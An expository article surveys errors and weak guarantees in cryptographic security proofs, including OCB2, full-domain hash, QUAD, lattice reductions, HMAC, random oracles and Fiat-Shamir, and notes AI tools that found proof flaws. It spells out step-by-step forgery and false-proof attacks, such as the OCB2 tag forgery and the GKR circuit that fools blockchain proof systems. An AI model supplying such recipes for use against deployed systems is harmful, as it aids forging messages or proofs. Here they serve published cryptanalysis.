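OCB2 is a fast method of authenticated encryption, which hides a message and adds a tag that reveals any tampering. Phillip Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an ISO standard in 2009. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue and Minematsu, 2018) showed that an attacker who has seen one suitable message encrypted can forge another.

OCB2 uses a block cipher such as AES, a keyed function E that scrambles a block of 128 bits. The sender encrypts the nonce N to get a secret value L = E(N), and uses multiples of L as masks. The multiplication follows special rules under which addition is XOR, so that 6L = 4L ⊕ 2L. Let len be a fixed block that encodes the length of a full block. The sender encrypts a message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, as

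- C₁ = 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ M₁)
- C₂ = M₂ ⊕ E(4L ⊕ len)
- tag = E(12L ⊕ M₁ ⊕ M₂).

The last block is encrypted differently from the others. In a one-block message, the only block is the last, so the ciphertext is M₁ ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len) and the tag is E(6L ⊕ M₁). For the first block, the mask 2L is XORed into both the input and the output of E if another block follows, but only into the input if none does.

Rogaway proved that it is safe to combine these two ways of masking as long as nobody uses the same mask in both. His proof for OCB2 assumed that the scheme always obeys this rule. A sender obeys it, because every message has a new nonce and so a new L. But an attacker can take the nonce of a two-block message and submit a one-block ciphertext with it. The receiver then breaks the rule by using 2L on only one side of E, after the sender used it on both. Minematsu (2018) writes in *An Analysis of Parallelizable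 Authenticated Encryption* that the 2004 paper dealt with this step only briefly.

The smallest forgery takes two steps.

1. Obtain the encryption of a message whose first block is len and whose second block, M₂, is known. C₁ is then 2L ⊕ E(2L ⊕ len), and M₂ ⊕ C₂ is E(4L ⊕ len).
2. Send the receiver the single block C₁ ⊕ len, with the same nonce and with M₂ ⊕ C₂ as the tag.

The receiver removes the mask by XORing the block with E(2L ⊕ len). The two copies of this value cancel, leaving the message 2L ⊕ len. The receiver then computes the tag for this message, E(6L ⊕ 2L ⊕ len). Since 6L ⊕ 2L = 4L, this equals E(4L ⊕ len), the tag that the attacker sent, so the receiver accepts the forged message.

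The same forgery works with blocks of four bits. Let len = 0100 and L = 0011, so 2L = 0110, 4L = 1100 and 6L = 1010. Suppose E(0010) = 1011 and E(1000) = 0101, and let M₂ = 1001. The sender transmits C₁ = 1101 and C₂ = 1100. The attacker changes these into the block 1001 with the tag 0101. The receiver computes the message as 1001 ⊕ 1011 = 0010 and its tag as E(1010 ⊕ 0010) = E(1000) = 0101, which matches the attacker's tag.

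The forgery works every time, with any block cipher, and requires only a few XORs. An attacker who also sees the decrypted message can work out L from it, and so knows one input of E and its output. With further queries, they can obtain E's output for any input and forge any message. Inoue and Minematsu at first reported that OCB2 still kept messages secret, but within three weeks Bertram Poettering and Tetsu Iwata had shown how to decrypt messages too. The four then jointly published *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019), and ISO began removing the scheme from its standards.

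The repair adds one XOR per message. If the last block also has its mask on both sides of E, the proof holds with essentially the bounds that Rogaway had claimed. But the repaired scheme is incompatible with existing OCB2 products. The attacks do not affect OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after OCB2. The cryptographer Bernstein (2018) called the OCB2 story "terrifying" but acknowledged that Rogaway had recommended OCB3 for years.

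XLS also failed completely. It was designed to encrypt messages without making them longer, even when they do not fill a whole number of blocks. Mridul Nandi showed in 2014 that three queries are enough to distinguish it from an ideal cipher with an advantage of about 1/2. Its designers' proof could not be saved, and XLS was withdrawn. Koblitz and Menezes nominate Nandi, half seriously, for an award because he and his coauthors have found errors in so many proofs.

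### Why reviewers miss errors

Koblitz and Menezes blame the way cryptographers publish. Researchers need many papers to advance their careers, and most go to conferences with strict deadlines, so authors and reviewers both work in a hurry. The proofs are usually in an appendix, which reviewers are not expected to read. Journals have trouble finding referees willing to spend the time, since the credit goes to people who write papers. The number of papers posted to the field's main preprint archive also grew, from fewer than four a week in 2002 to 24 a week in 2018.

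In their 2006 paper on triple encryption, Bellare and Rogaway warned that many proofs had become "essentially unverifiable" and that a "crisis of rigor" might be approaching. That paper's proof is also on the list of ten.

Outside researchers had studied OCB2 extensively, so neglect does not fully explain why the error went unnoticed. Some had worked out how much data an attacker needs before the proven bound becomes meaningless, and others had studied what happens when a sender repeats a nonce. A 2013 paper claimed to prove all versions of OCB secure under a weaker assumption, but it was wrong about OCB2. Inoue and Minematsu found the error while rereading the original proof for their own education. They believed in the design and tried several times to repair the proof before they realized they had an attack. Minematsu concluded that active checking by third parties matters even more than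 the quality of proofs.

### Errors found with AI

AI now does some of that checking. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026) tested an internal version of Google's model on a preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev, *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. A SNARG is a short proof that a long computation was done correctly. A phone could use one to check the work of a cloud server. Existing SNARGs this general rely on idealized hash functions, less trusted assumptions or extremely complex machinery. Guan and Yogev claimed to need only learning with errors (LWE), the widely studied assumption that linear equations with small random errors are hard to solve.

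Their construction used random bits to compress a long proof into a short digest, called a shadow. If two valid proofs agreed on the part a verifier examines, the definition required their shadows to be identical for every choice of the random bits. The construction only made them identical with high probability. The security argument needed the stronger property, because a cheating prover could look for the rare random bits that give different shadows and use them to support a false statement.

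The researchers had instructed Gemini to write a review, criticize its own findings, revise the review and repeat. Two outside cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, confirmed that the gap was fatal, and Guan and Yogev agreed. According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Guan and Yogev announced the problem a few days after people had celebrated the preprint online. They did not know how to fix it, so they withdrew the main claim and kept other parts of the paper.

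Lukasz Olejnik, a computer scientist without a doctorate in cryptography or mathematics, has used AI to look for attacks directly. In August 2026 he examined a newly published scheme for computing on encrypted data and found a failure the same day. Olejnik explains in *AI grinding* that the scheme uses random noise to hide its secret key, but first passes the noise through an encoding based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For a family of noise distributions that the scheme's paper allowed, the encoding turns the noise into zero.

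An example with ordinary numbers shows why this is fatal. Suppose the public key consists of a = 5 and b = a·s + noise, modulo 17, where s is secret. Without the noise, b = 1, and anyone can find s = 7 by dividing b by a. The real scheme uses polynomials, but the same division usually gives the key. The paper's reduction from Ring-LWE, a version of LWE for polynomials, also fails, because it changes the noise distribution that the paper claims it preserves.

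Olejnik reports other breaks, some found with the mathematician Bartosz Naskrecki. One is in a commitment scheme, which is supposed to bind a person to a hidden message. The verification rule allows a multiplier of zero, which reduces the equation to 0 = 0, so the person can claim to have committed to any message.

These cases suggest that AI can remove part of the obstacle Koblitz and Menezes describe. A model can do the tedious first reading, so experts can spend their time on its objections. How much time this saves depends on how many of the objections are wrong. Olejnik says he has to discard most of the ideas his AI tools generate. Woodruff and colleagues mention that Gemini also flagged less relevant issues, but, as zkSecurity points out, they give no rate of false alarms. An attack is usually easier to check than a gap in a proof. Anyone can put zero into the commitment equation and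 see the result, whereas it took two specialists to confirm the SNARG error.

The models found these errors strikingly fast compared with the 14 years that OCB2's error lasted. But people publish their successes, so these examples are little guide to how many errors the models miss. Researchers writing machine-checked proofs have also found flaws in the security proofs of the signature schemes Dilithium and SPHINCS+. AI makes papers easier to write too, and zkSecurity expects conferences to receive more than their reviewers can check. Google has already used a similar method to give authors feedback on papers they were submitting to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Olejnik expects more errors to turn up in papers from earlier years than in new ones.

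## Bounds too loose to guarantee anything

A correct security proof can still guarantee almost nothing, as the repaired theorem for OAEP does at 1,024 bits. The strength of the guarantee depends on how much efficiency the reduction loses. Suppose an adversary runs for time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction turns it into an algorithm that solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as T′ε/(Tε′), which is the solver's work per success divided by the adversary's. If the problem takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps and the gap is 2⁴⁰, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁰ steps.

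### Full-domain hash signatures

Full-domain hash (FDH), which Bellare and Rogaway introduced, is about the simplest way to sign with RSA that has a security proof. The signature is the e-th root, modulo N, of the message's hash, which is a number the same size as N. Screening checks signatures of this kind in batches.

The original proof uses the same type of reduction as the proof for screening. The reduction gives one message the hash y, whose root it has to find, and every other message a hash rᵉ, whose root r it already has. Only a forgery on the message with hash y reveals the root of y, so the reduction has to guess in advance which message the forger will choose. If the forger makes 2⁶⁰ hash queries, the guess is right about once in 2⁶⁰ attempts.

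A common estimate is that breaking RSA with a 2,048-bit modulus takes 2¹¹² steps. The theorem then guarantees only that a forgery takes 2¹¹² / 2⁶⁰ = 2⁵² steps, which is less work than making the hash queries.

In 2000, Coron's *On the exact security of Full Domain Hash* gave a better reduction. It gives each of many messages the hash y·rᵉ, with a fresh r for each message. Dividing a forged signature on any of these messages by that message's r gives the eth root of y. For example, let N = 33, e = 3, y = 5 and r = 2. The hash is 5 × 2³ = 40, which is 7 mod 33. The forger returns 28, the cube root of 7, and dividing by 2 gives 14, the cube root of 5.

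The reduction cannot sign these messages, so it fails if the forger asks for a signature on one. To limit this risk, it gives each message, with probability p, a hash it can sign, and otherwise a hash containing y. If the forger requests s signatures, the reduction succeeds with probability pˢ(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1 − 1/(s + 1). With three signatures, p is 3/4 and the reduction succeeds 27 times in 256, or about 11% of the time, however many hashes the forger computes. When s is large, the probability is about 1/(2.7s).

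With 2³⁰ signatures, the guarantee for the same RSA key rises from 2⁵² to 2⁸² steps, ignoring the factor of 2.7. Both figures assume that the reduction takes about as long as the forger. Coron pointed out that a signer can refuse to sign more than 2³⁰ messages, but only the attacker's computers limit how many hashes the attacker can compute. Zanella Béguelin, Grégoire and colleagues produced machine-checked proofs of both reductions in *Formally Certifying the Security of Digital Signature Schemes*, so the weaker figure did not result from a mistake.

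### The loss that seemed unavoidable

Two years later, Coron argued in *Optimal Security Proofs for PSS and other Signature Schemes* that any reduction from inverting RSA to forging FDH signatures must lose a factor of about s. His argument takes a reduction that supposedly loses less and runs it without a forger.

1. Ask the reduction to sign a message M, and keep the signature.
2. Return the reduction to the state it was in before the request.
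3. Give it the same signature as a forgery on M.

After step 2 the reduction has no record of signing M, so it accepts the forgery and uses it to invert RSA. If the reduction succeeded much more often than once in s attempts, these three steps would invert RSA efficiently without a forger.

In *Optimal Security Proofs for Full Domain Hash, Revisited* (2012), Kakvi and Kiltz found a gap in this argument, listed under "signature schemes" in the table of ten flawed proofs. Coron had assumed that the reduction gives the forger a genuine public key, so that each message has exactly one valid signature. But a reduction could supply a fake key that allows several. The signature from step 1 may then differ from the one a real forger would produce, and may not help invert RSA. Coron's argument holds if anyone can check that a public key is genuine, but nobody knows how to do this for RSA with the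 exponents people use.

Kakvi and Kiltz then gave a tight proof using fake keys. Under such a key, each hash has several e-th roots, and the reduction has one of them. The forger cannot tell which, so it will probably produce a different one, and finding two roots of the same number is supposed to be infeasible. The proof assumes that nobody can efficiently distinguish fake keys from genuine ones. This assumption, called Phi-Hiding, dates from 1999 and is stronger than the one-wayness of RSA. The only known way to break it at relevant sizes is to factor N.

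Guaranteeing that forgery takes 2⁸⁰ steps when the forger can get 2³⁰ signatures requires a modulus of about 2,432 bits under the older proof and 1,248 under the tight one. Signing time grows roughly with the cube of the length of the modulus, so the longer one would make signing about seven times slower.

Another solution is to change the scheme. Bellare and Rogaway's Probabilistic Signature Scheme (PSS) hashes each message together with a random string called a salt, so one message has many possible hashes. The reduction can construct some of these with known roots and use y in others. The original tight proof needed a salt of about 180 bits, but Coron showed that 30 bits are enough for a billion signatures.

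### Two vacuous guarantees

The Blum-Blum-Shub generator expands a short random seed into a long stream of bits that look random. It repeatedly squares a number modulo n, the product of two large primes, and outputs the last few bits of each result. Any method of distinguishing the stream from random bits could be used to factor n. Researchers had proved that the generator can safely output on the order of log log n bits per squaring. For a 768-bit modulus, log log n is about 9.6 with both logarithms to base 2, and some authors concluded that 9 bits were safe.

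That theorem describes what happens as n grows, and "on the order of" leaves out an unknown constant. Koblitz and Menezes instead used the best explicit bounds available. One guaranteed security only against adversaries whose running time is less than a huge negative number. The other allowed a positive running time, but only 2 to a large negative power, a tiny fraction of one step.

The stream cipher QUAD was presented in 2006 as both practical and provably secure. It keeps a secret list of numbers and uses public quadratic polynomials to compute each block of output and the next secret list. The proof turns any efficient attack on QUAD into a method for solving a random system of quadratic equations, a problem known as MQ. QUAD's designers reported speeds for three versions, but *Analysis of QUAD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2007) found that none of the three had a meaningful guarantee.

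| Numbers in the secret list | Possible values of each | Processor cycles to solve the equations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 256 | 2⁴⁵ | Broken |
| 40 | 16 | 2⁷¹ | Unprovable |
| 160 | 2 | 2¹⁴⁰ | Unproven |

Yang and colleagues solved the equations for the smallest version in a few hours, and calculated that an attack on the cipher itself would take about 2⁶⁶ cycles. They knew of no practical attack on the second version. But its equations can be solved in fewer than the 2⁸⁰ cycles the cipher was supposed to withstand, so even a perfectly tight reduction could not prove it secure. For the third version, which the designers recommended, the equations are hard to solve but the reduction is too loose. It would guarantee that an attack takes 2⁸⁰ steps only if solving the equations took about 2²²³.

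The designers had acknowledged that the third version was not proven secure. A version with 350 variables had a meaningful guarantee against the equation-solving methods known in 2007, but the designers had not reported its speed.

### Lattice schemes

Some of the largest published gaps concern lattice schemes, the leading replacements for cryptography that quantum computers could break. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions or more. In 2005 Oded Regev proved that anyone who can solve random instances of learning with errors (LWE) can use a quantum computer to find sets of fairly short, independent vectors in any lattice. This worst-case to average-case reduction shows that random LWE instances are at least as hard as the hardest instances of the lattice problem. The cryptographer Chris Peikert has written that such reductions give a "hard-and-fast guarantee"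 of security.

Koblitz and Menezes cite a calculation that gives a tightness gap of 2⁵⁰⁴ for one reasonable choice of parameters. An efficient attack on LWE would contradict the assumed hardness of the lattice problem only if that problem were assumed to take more than 2⁵⁰⁴ steps. The further reductions that connect the schemes to LWE widen the gap.

The guarantee also depends on how short the vectors have to be. Finding vectors very close to the shortest possible is known to be hard, and finding much longer ones is easy. The reduction produces vectors of intermediate length, and few researchers have studied how hard those are to find. In *Concrete Analysis of Approximate Ideal-SIVP to Decision Ring-LWE Reduction*, Koblitz, Samajder and colleagues (2022) examined a similar theorem for Ring-LWE and concluded that, at the proposed key sizes, the vectors would be so long that finding them is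 probably not hard.

Gärtner's *Concrete Security from Worst-Case to Average-Case Lattice Reductions* (2023) calculates how large a dimension an LWE scheme needs for Regev's theorem to guarantee its security. Typical schemes use a dimension of about 1,000 and aim for 256-bit security, meaning that attacks should take about 2²⁵⁶ steps. Even after making the reduction more efficient, Gärtner needed a dimension of about 35,800 to guarantee 128-bit security.

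Much of the increase comes from adversaries that rarely succeed. A claim of 128-bit security has to cover an adversary that takes a single step and succeeds with probability ε = 2⁻¹²⁸. The reduction's running time grows with 1/ε³, which is 2³⁸⁴ for this adversary. But Gärtner still needed a dimension of about 9,400 when he ignored the running time.

He rejects the theorem as a strong reason to prefer existing schemes to NTRU, an older lattice scheme, though he does not consider those schemes insecure. Daniele Micciancio and Regev had claimed more modestly that the reduction shows the design has no fundamental flaws. Gärtner allows that this may be reasonable for very large dimensions but finds little support for it at the sizes people use.

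### The HMAC dispute

HMAC is a popular way to turn a hash function into a message authentication code. The hash function processes a message block by block, using a smaller compression function to mix each block into a running state of c bits. In 2006 Mihir Bellare published a new security proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC. The proof shows that if the compression function looks random to anyone who doesn't know its secret starting state, which serves as the key, then so does NMAC.

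To calculate a security limit from this theorem, Bellare had to estimate how well an attacker could distinguish the compression function from a random one. He assumed that the best general attack was to guess the key, and concluded that NMAC was secure up to roughly 2^(c/2)/r queries for messages of r blocks. The hash function SHA-1 has c = 160, so the limit was 2⁶⁰ queries for messages of up to 2²⁰ blocks.

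In 2012 Koblitz and Menezes objected that Bellare's reduction uses a pair of messages that maximizes a certain probability. Such a pair must exist, but nobody knows a feasible way to find it. They argued that if the reduction can have information of this kind built in, the compression function must also resist attacks that have it built in.

Some of those attacks are much better than guessing the key. For example, some input block must make the fifth bit of the output 1 under more keys than any other block does. An algorithm with this block built in queries it and guesses "compression function" if the fifth bit of the output is 1, and "random" if it is 0. With 2¹⁶⁰ possible keys, chance alone would make the number of ones differ from half by roughly 2⁸⁰, which gives the algorithm an advantage of around 2⁻⁸⁰. A single guess at the key is right with probability only 2⁻¹⁶⁰. When Koblitz and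 Menezes repeated Bellare's calculation with this kind of attack, the limit fell to at most 2^(c/4)/√r, or 2³⁰ queries for SHA-1.

Bellare replied by email that security analysis with explicit numbers is inherently "non-uniform", meaning that it allows such built-in information. He added that he had not expected anyone unfamiliar with this to read his paper. Many theorists prefer the non-uniform setting because a scheme that resists adversaries with extra information is more secure. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the theorem then also needs a stronger assumption, which is hard to test because cryptanalysts look for attacks they can run.

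Bellare's reply defends the theorem but not the figure of 2⁶⁰. That figure doesn't follow in the non-uniform setting, where guessing the key is not the best attack on the compression function. But the lower figure doesn't indicate that HMAC is weak, because nobody can write down the algorithm it is based on. An older proof is tight, but it assumes that collisions in the hash function are hard to find, which has turned out to be false for some hash functions.

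A similar mistake hid a large gap in WOTS-PRF, a signature scheme built from a keyed function. Its designers claimed that at most two keys could send the same input to the same output, and calculated a loss of 2⁶³. Their argument relied on an algorithm that nobody knows how to construct. For a random function with 256-bit keys and outputs, one would expect 98 keys to send some input to the same output, which makes the loss about 2⁴¹⁶.

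### Loose bounds and real attacks

A loose bound can reflect a real weakness. Security definitions usually consider one user, but an attacker may need to break only one of many. The natural reduction for MACs guesses which of n users the adversary will attack, so it loses a factor of n. In *Another Look at Tightness* (2011), Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar showed that ignoring this loss can leave a MAC with less security than intended.

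An attacker can collect every user's tag on the same message, then compute that message's tag under one key after another and compare each result with the whole list. With 80-bit keys and 2²⁰ (about a million) users, this should find one user's key after about 2⁶⁰ attempts instead of 2⁸⁰. Researchers have found similar attacks on several encryption schemes, including OCB. Longer keys are an effective defense, since the same attack on 128-bit keys would take 2¹⁰⁸ attempts.

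MQDSS, a signature scheme based on the MQ problem, was also weaker than its designers had claimed. Their security proof was loose and purely asymptotic, and they chose the parameters by estimating how many operations the best attacks on MQ would take. One set was supposed to give 128-bit security, but in August 2019 Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations. The attack is consistent with the proof, which didn't guarantee security for any particular parameters.

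QUAD is weaker evidence that loose bounds lead to attacks, because the equations behind the broken version were easy to solve. The loose bound in the FDH proof did not reveal an attack, and cryptographers later found a tight proof by accepting another assumption.

Koblitz and Menezes themselves give an example in which following the bound would be foolish. In elliptic-curve cryptography, users can share one curve or each choose their own. If they share one, a tight proof shows that finding the key of any one of them is as hard as finding the key of a user chosen in advance. No such proof is known if they choose different curves, yet it would be strange to conclude that private keys are safer when everyone depends on the same curve.

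They still think a large gap should be taken seriously until someone finds a tight proof or a convincing argument that the gap is harmless. Larger keys can compensate for a known loss, but the loss may depend on how much the system is used. *Almost Tight Multi-User Security under Adaptive Corruptions from LWE* points out that designers may not know in advance how many users a system will have, or how many signatures and ciphertexts those users will produce. If designers underestimate these numbers, the proof no longer supports the promised security. Researchers have therefore developed signature, encryption and key agreement schemes whose proofs lose little or nothing as the number of users grows.

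### How standards choose key sizes

Standards bodies generally ignore tightness gaps when they recommend key sizes, according to Koblitz and Menezes. Designers of lattice schemes usually estimate how much computation the best known attacks on LWE require and choose parameters that make those attacks infeasible. Kyber, the encryption scheme that NIST selected for standardization, relies on such estimates. The specification of another scheme, FrodoKEM, includes a reduction from a worst-case lattice problem, but Gärtner notes that the reduction is only a qualitative argument and doesn't determine the parameters.

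The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, once changed a design so that a tight proof would apply. In 2002 three researchers published a tight proof that Schnorr signatures, a scheme based on discrete logarithms, are as secure with many users as with one. In 2015 Daniel Bernstein found an error in it. He also proved that the tight result holds if the signer includes the public key in the hash, and the IETF made this mandatory. Other researchers later found a tight proof that doesn't need the extra input, though it uses stronger assumptions. Koblitz and Menezes find the episode peculiar because the usual proofs for even a single user are very loose.

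## Proofs that treat a hash function as random

The proofs for OAEP and full-domain hash signatures replace the hash function with a random oracle, a public random function that everyone, including the attacker, can query. *Random Oracles are Practical* (Bellare and Rogaway, 1993) recommended this as a general method. Designers prove their protocol secure with the random oracle, then replace the oracle with a real hash function. Protocols designed this way were much more efficient than those with standard proofs. But no theorem shows that a protocol stays secure after the replacement, and Bellare and Rogaway warned that the proof does not guarantee this.

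When a proof treats the hash function as random, the reduction answers the adversary's hash queries. The OAEP reduction can therefore see what the adversary hashes, and the full-domain hash reduction can choose answers that help the proof. Real attackers run the hash function on their own computers, where nobody can record their queries or choose the answers.

A real hash function also has a short public description, its program, which a random oracle lacks. All the known counterexamples exploit this difference.

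### A signature scheme that reveals its key

Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi (1998), in *The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited*, constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. A simpler version of their idea works against a single hash function, such as SHA-256. It adds a rule to a secure signature scheme that the signer reveals the secret key if the oracle's answer to a message equals the message's SHA-256 hash. A random oracle gives this answer with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the scheme can still be proved secure. If the signer then uses SHA-256 in place of the oracle, signing any message reveals the key.

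A designer could avoid this trap by picking a different hash function, so Canetti and colleagues let the attacker describe whichever one was chosen in the message. The signer now does the following.

1. Treat the message as a computer program, and run it with its own text as the input.
2. If the output equals the hash of the message, reveal the secret key.
3. Otherwise, sign the message as usual.

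If the hash function is a random oracle, an attacker can exploit this scheme only by writing a program that predicts the oracle's answer to the program's own text. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts have a chance of only 2⁻¹⁹⁶. With a real hash function, the attacker sends the function's code as the message. The signer runs the code on that message, gets the message's hash, and reveals the key. Drawing the hash function at random from a large family doesn't help, because the users have to know which function they are using, and the attacker can write that choice into the program.

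This version has a technical flaw because the signer may have to run very slow programs. Every real hash function runs in polynomial time, but no single polynomial bounds the running time of all of them, so a time limit that allows them all would make the signer inefficient. In the final version, the attacker adds a short proof that the program gives the right output, using a proof system by Silvio Micali. The signer checks this proof, which is much faster than running the program. The same technique gives an encryption scheme whose receiver reveals the decryption key.

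Canetti and colleagues called their examples "unnatural", and nobody would design such a scheme in earnest. But they could add the same flaw to practically any scheme without affecting its proof. The examples refuted the widespread belief among cryptographers that a proof with a random oracle at least ruled out structural flaws, so that any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

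They also showed that no hash function can be correlation-intractable, a property that many proofs seem to need. A relation between inputs and outputs, such as "the output is all zeros", is rare if nobody can feasibly find an input to a random oracle that satisfies it. A hash function is correlation-intractable if finding an input that satisfies a rare relation is infeasible for every such relation, even for someone who has the function's code. The relation "the output is what the input, run as a program, produces on itself" is rare for a random oracle, but any real hash function satisfies it when the input is the function's own code.

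### Replacing the verifier with a hash function

Correlation intractability matters most for the Fiat-Shamir transform, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The transform turns an exchange of messages between a prover and a verifier into a single message that anyone can check later.

The owner of the ElGamal key h = gˣ can show in three messages that she knows x without revealing it.

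1. She picks a random r and sends a = gʳ.
2. The verifier replies with a random number c, called the challenge.
3. She sends z = r + cx.

The verifier accepts if gᶻ = a·hᶜ. In the earlier example modulo 23, g was 2, x was 6 and h was 18. If r = 3 and c = 4, she sends a = 8 and then z = 27, which she can reduce to 5 because the powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps. Both sides equal 9 modulo 23, so the verifier accepts.

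Someone who doesn't know x can cheat if they know the challenge in advance. If they know that c will be 4, they can choose z = 1 first and then work out that a must be 12, since 12 × 18⁴ leaves a remainder of 2, which is g¹. The protocol is secure because the prover has to send a before learning c.

In the Fiat-Shamir version, the prover computes c by hashing a together with the statement, here the public key h. If she also includes a message in the hash, the result is a signature on that message. A cheater who can't answer the challenge can change a and try again, but if the hash function is a random oracle, each attempt gives a new random challenge. Matthew Green's blog post *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)* considers a protocol in which one of 2²⁵⁶ challenges lets a cheater succeed. After 2⁵⁰ attempts, the cheater's chance of success is only 2⁻²⁰⁶.

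Programmers have sometimes left the statement out of the hash. A cheater can then pick a, compute c, choose any z, and solve the verifier's equation for h. The forum post *Attacks on Fiat-Shamir* explains that this produces a valid proof of knowledge of the secret exponent for h, though the cheater never knew that exponent. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed mistakes that let users forge proofs in several implementations of the transform. These attacks are not evidence against the random oracle model, because including the statement in the hash prevents them.

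Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai had shown a more basic problem in 2003. Their paper, *On the (In)security of the Fiat-Shamir Paradigm*, proved that the transform can fail whichever hash function the designer chooses. They constructed identification schemes that are secure as live conversations but insecure once the transform turns them into signature schemes. The verifier in these schemes also accepts a prover who shows advance knowledge of the challenge. No prover can do that in a live conversation, but Fiat-Shamir computes the challenge with a known program, which lets a forger show that knowledge.

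*Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation* (Arnon and Yogev, 2025) describes a toy protocol in which the prover claims that some input makes a program C output the string y. She registers a fingerprint of C, commits to an input w, receives a random challenge, and then reveals C and w. The verifier accepts if C, run on w, outputs either y or a 0 followed by the challenge. When the prover and verifier interact, the second option is useless to a cheater, because she has to fix C and w before the challenge arrives. After the Fiat-Shamir transform, she can write a program that computes the challenge itself and outputs it with a 0 in front. The verifier will then accept her false claim that this program outputs a string beginning with 1.

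### A false proof in a standard protocol

For more than twenty years, every protocol known to fail in this way had been designed to fail. In January 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov published *How to Prove False Statements*, which attacked a standard protocol. They broke a system based on GKR, a protocol named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Guy Rothblum that lets a verifier check a long computation with much less work than repeating it.

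The computation is a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications in a finite number system. The prover commits to a secret input w and claims that the circuit C gives the output y. If y consists of two numbers, the verifier takes the straight line whose value is the first number at 0 and the second at 1, and picks a random point r. The prover must then show that the line for the circuit's real output has the same value at r as the line for the claimed output. The protocol works backward through the circuit, turning a claim about each layer into a claim about the one before it, until it reaches the committed input.

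If the claimed output is wrong, the two lines differ, so they meet at no more than one point. In a number system with 2¹²⁸ elements, a random r hits that point with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. The attack uses a circuit whose real output makes the lines meet at the Fiat-Shamir challenge.

1. Take the input w and treat it as the fingerprint of a circuit.
2. Compute the commitment to w.
3. Hash w, the output (0, 0) and the commitment, and call the result γ.
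4. Output the pair (γ, γ − 1).

The two outputs always differ by 1, so the circuit can never output (0, 0). The cheater claims that it does, and uses the circuit's own fingerprint as w. Fiat-Shamir computes the challenge by hashing the circuit's fingerprint, the claimed output and the commitment. The circuit hashed the same three values, so r = γ. If γ is 5, for example, the real output is (5, 4), and its line is 5 − X. This line and the line for (0, 0) both equal 0 at X = 5, so the first check passes, and the cheater can complete the rest of the proof honestly.

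The cheater could not have written the challenge directly into the circuit, because that would change the circuit's fingerprint and therefore the challenge. Giving the circuit its own fingerprint as an input avoids this circularity.

The second attack in the paper is more useful to an attacker than a false claim about two zeros, because it works for any circuit C and any desired output y\*. It uses the formula (a − b)(c − d) + d, which gives c when a is one more than b, and d when a equals b. The attacker builds a new circuit that computes C's true output y and then applies the formula to γ, γ − 1, y and y\*. The result is always y, so the new circuit gives the same output as C on every input. In the proof, however, the attacker pretends that the first two values were 0 and 0, which makes the formula give y\*. With y = 7 and y\* = 9, the real calculation is (5 − 4)(7 − 9) + 9 = 7, and the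 false one is (0 − 0)(7 − 9) + 9 = 9. The new circuit computes γ so that the next challenge falls where the false values and the real ones agree.

Testing this circuit on every possible input would reveal nothing wrong with it. Khovratovich and colleagues point out that any security guarantee would have to depend on how a circuit is written as well as on what it computes.

Blockchains use proofs of this kind to confirm that a batch of transactions is valid without every participant redoing the work. No verifier is available to send challenges, so these systems rely on Fiat-Shamir. According to Arnon and Yogev, the attack threatens several recent proof systems based on GKR, including some that secure blockchain networks. The attacker must get the verifier to accept a specially prepared circuit. The paper also gives versions of the attack whose circuit doesn't depend on the particular hash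 function, but these need either a very deep circuit or further assumptions.

### Fixes and further attacks

The attacking circuit has to compute the hash function and the commitment, so Khovratovich and colleagues suggest preventing it from doing so. A designer could limit the circuit's depth, which is the number of operations that have to follow one another, or choose a hash function that needs more depth than the circuit has. Rejecting circuits that visibly contain the hash function isn't enough, because a general-purpose circuit that runs whatever program it receives as input can run the attacking program too. Khovratovich and colleagues also don't know whether a protocol with a depth limit would be secure against other attacks.

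Arnon and Yogev consider such limits highly impractical, because hash functions are supposed to be fast and proof systems to handle large circuits. They propose making the challenge slow to compute but quick to check. The prover hashes the statement and her first message to get a puzzle, solves it, and then hashes the solution along with the rest to get the challenge. Solving the puzzle must take more steps than running the whole circuit, so the circuit cannot solve it. The cheater cannot supply the solution as an input either, because the first message commits to the input before the puzzle exists. Bitcoin's puzzles would be unsuitable, since a single lucky guess can solve one.

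They also explain why the usual proof for Fiat-Shamir doesn't rule out these attacks. The proof fixes the protocol before introducing the random oracle, so the circuit has no access to the oracle. They instead analyze a model in which circuits can query the oracle. Ordinary Fiat-Shamir is insecure in that model, but their version is provably secure for suitable three-message protocols. GKR has many more messages, and they leave the proof for such protocols to future work. Even for three messages, the model may not capture every attack on a real hash function.

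Fenzi's *How to prove more false statements* (August 2026) extended the attack to systems in which a program generates the statement. Many modern proof systems convert a program into a list of equations and then prove that the equations have a solution. If the first challenge depends only on the program, the program can compute that challenge and generate equations to fit a proof the cheater has already prepared. Variants of two well-known systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable. The remedy is to compute the first challenge from the generated equations. Fenzi proves that this makes the system as sound as the same protocol applied to equations that no program generated.

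Other researchers have tried to do without the random oracle. No hash function can resist every rare relation, but a proof for one particular protocol may need the hash function to resist only a few, and some special hash functions provably do so under standard assumptions. *Provably-Secure NIZKs From Multi-Round Oracle Proofs* (Ganesh and Weiss, 2026) uses such functions, which are called correlation-intractable. Arnon and Yogev note that these constructions are often too inefficient for practical use, and that nearly all deployed systems for short proofs of general computations still assume that the random oracle proof carries over to a real hash function.

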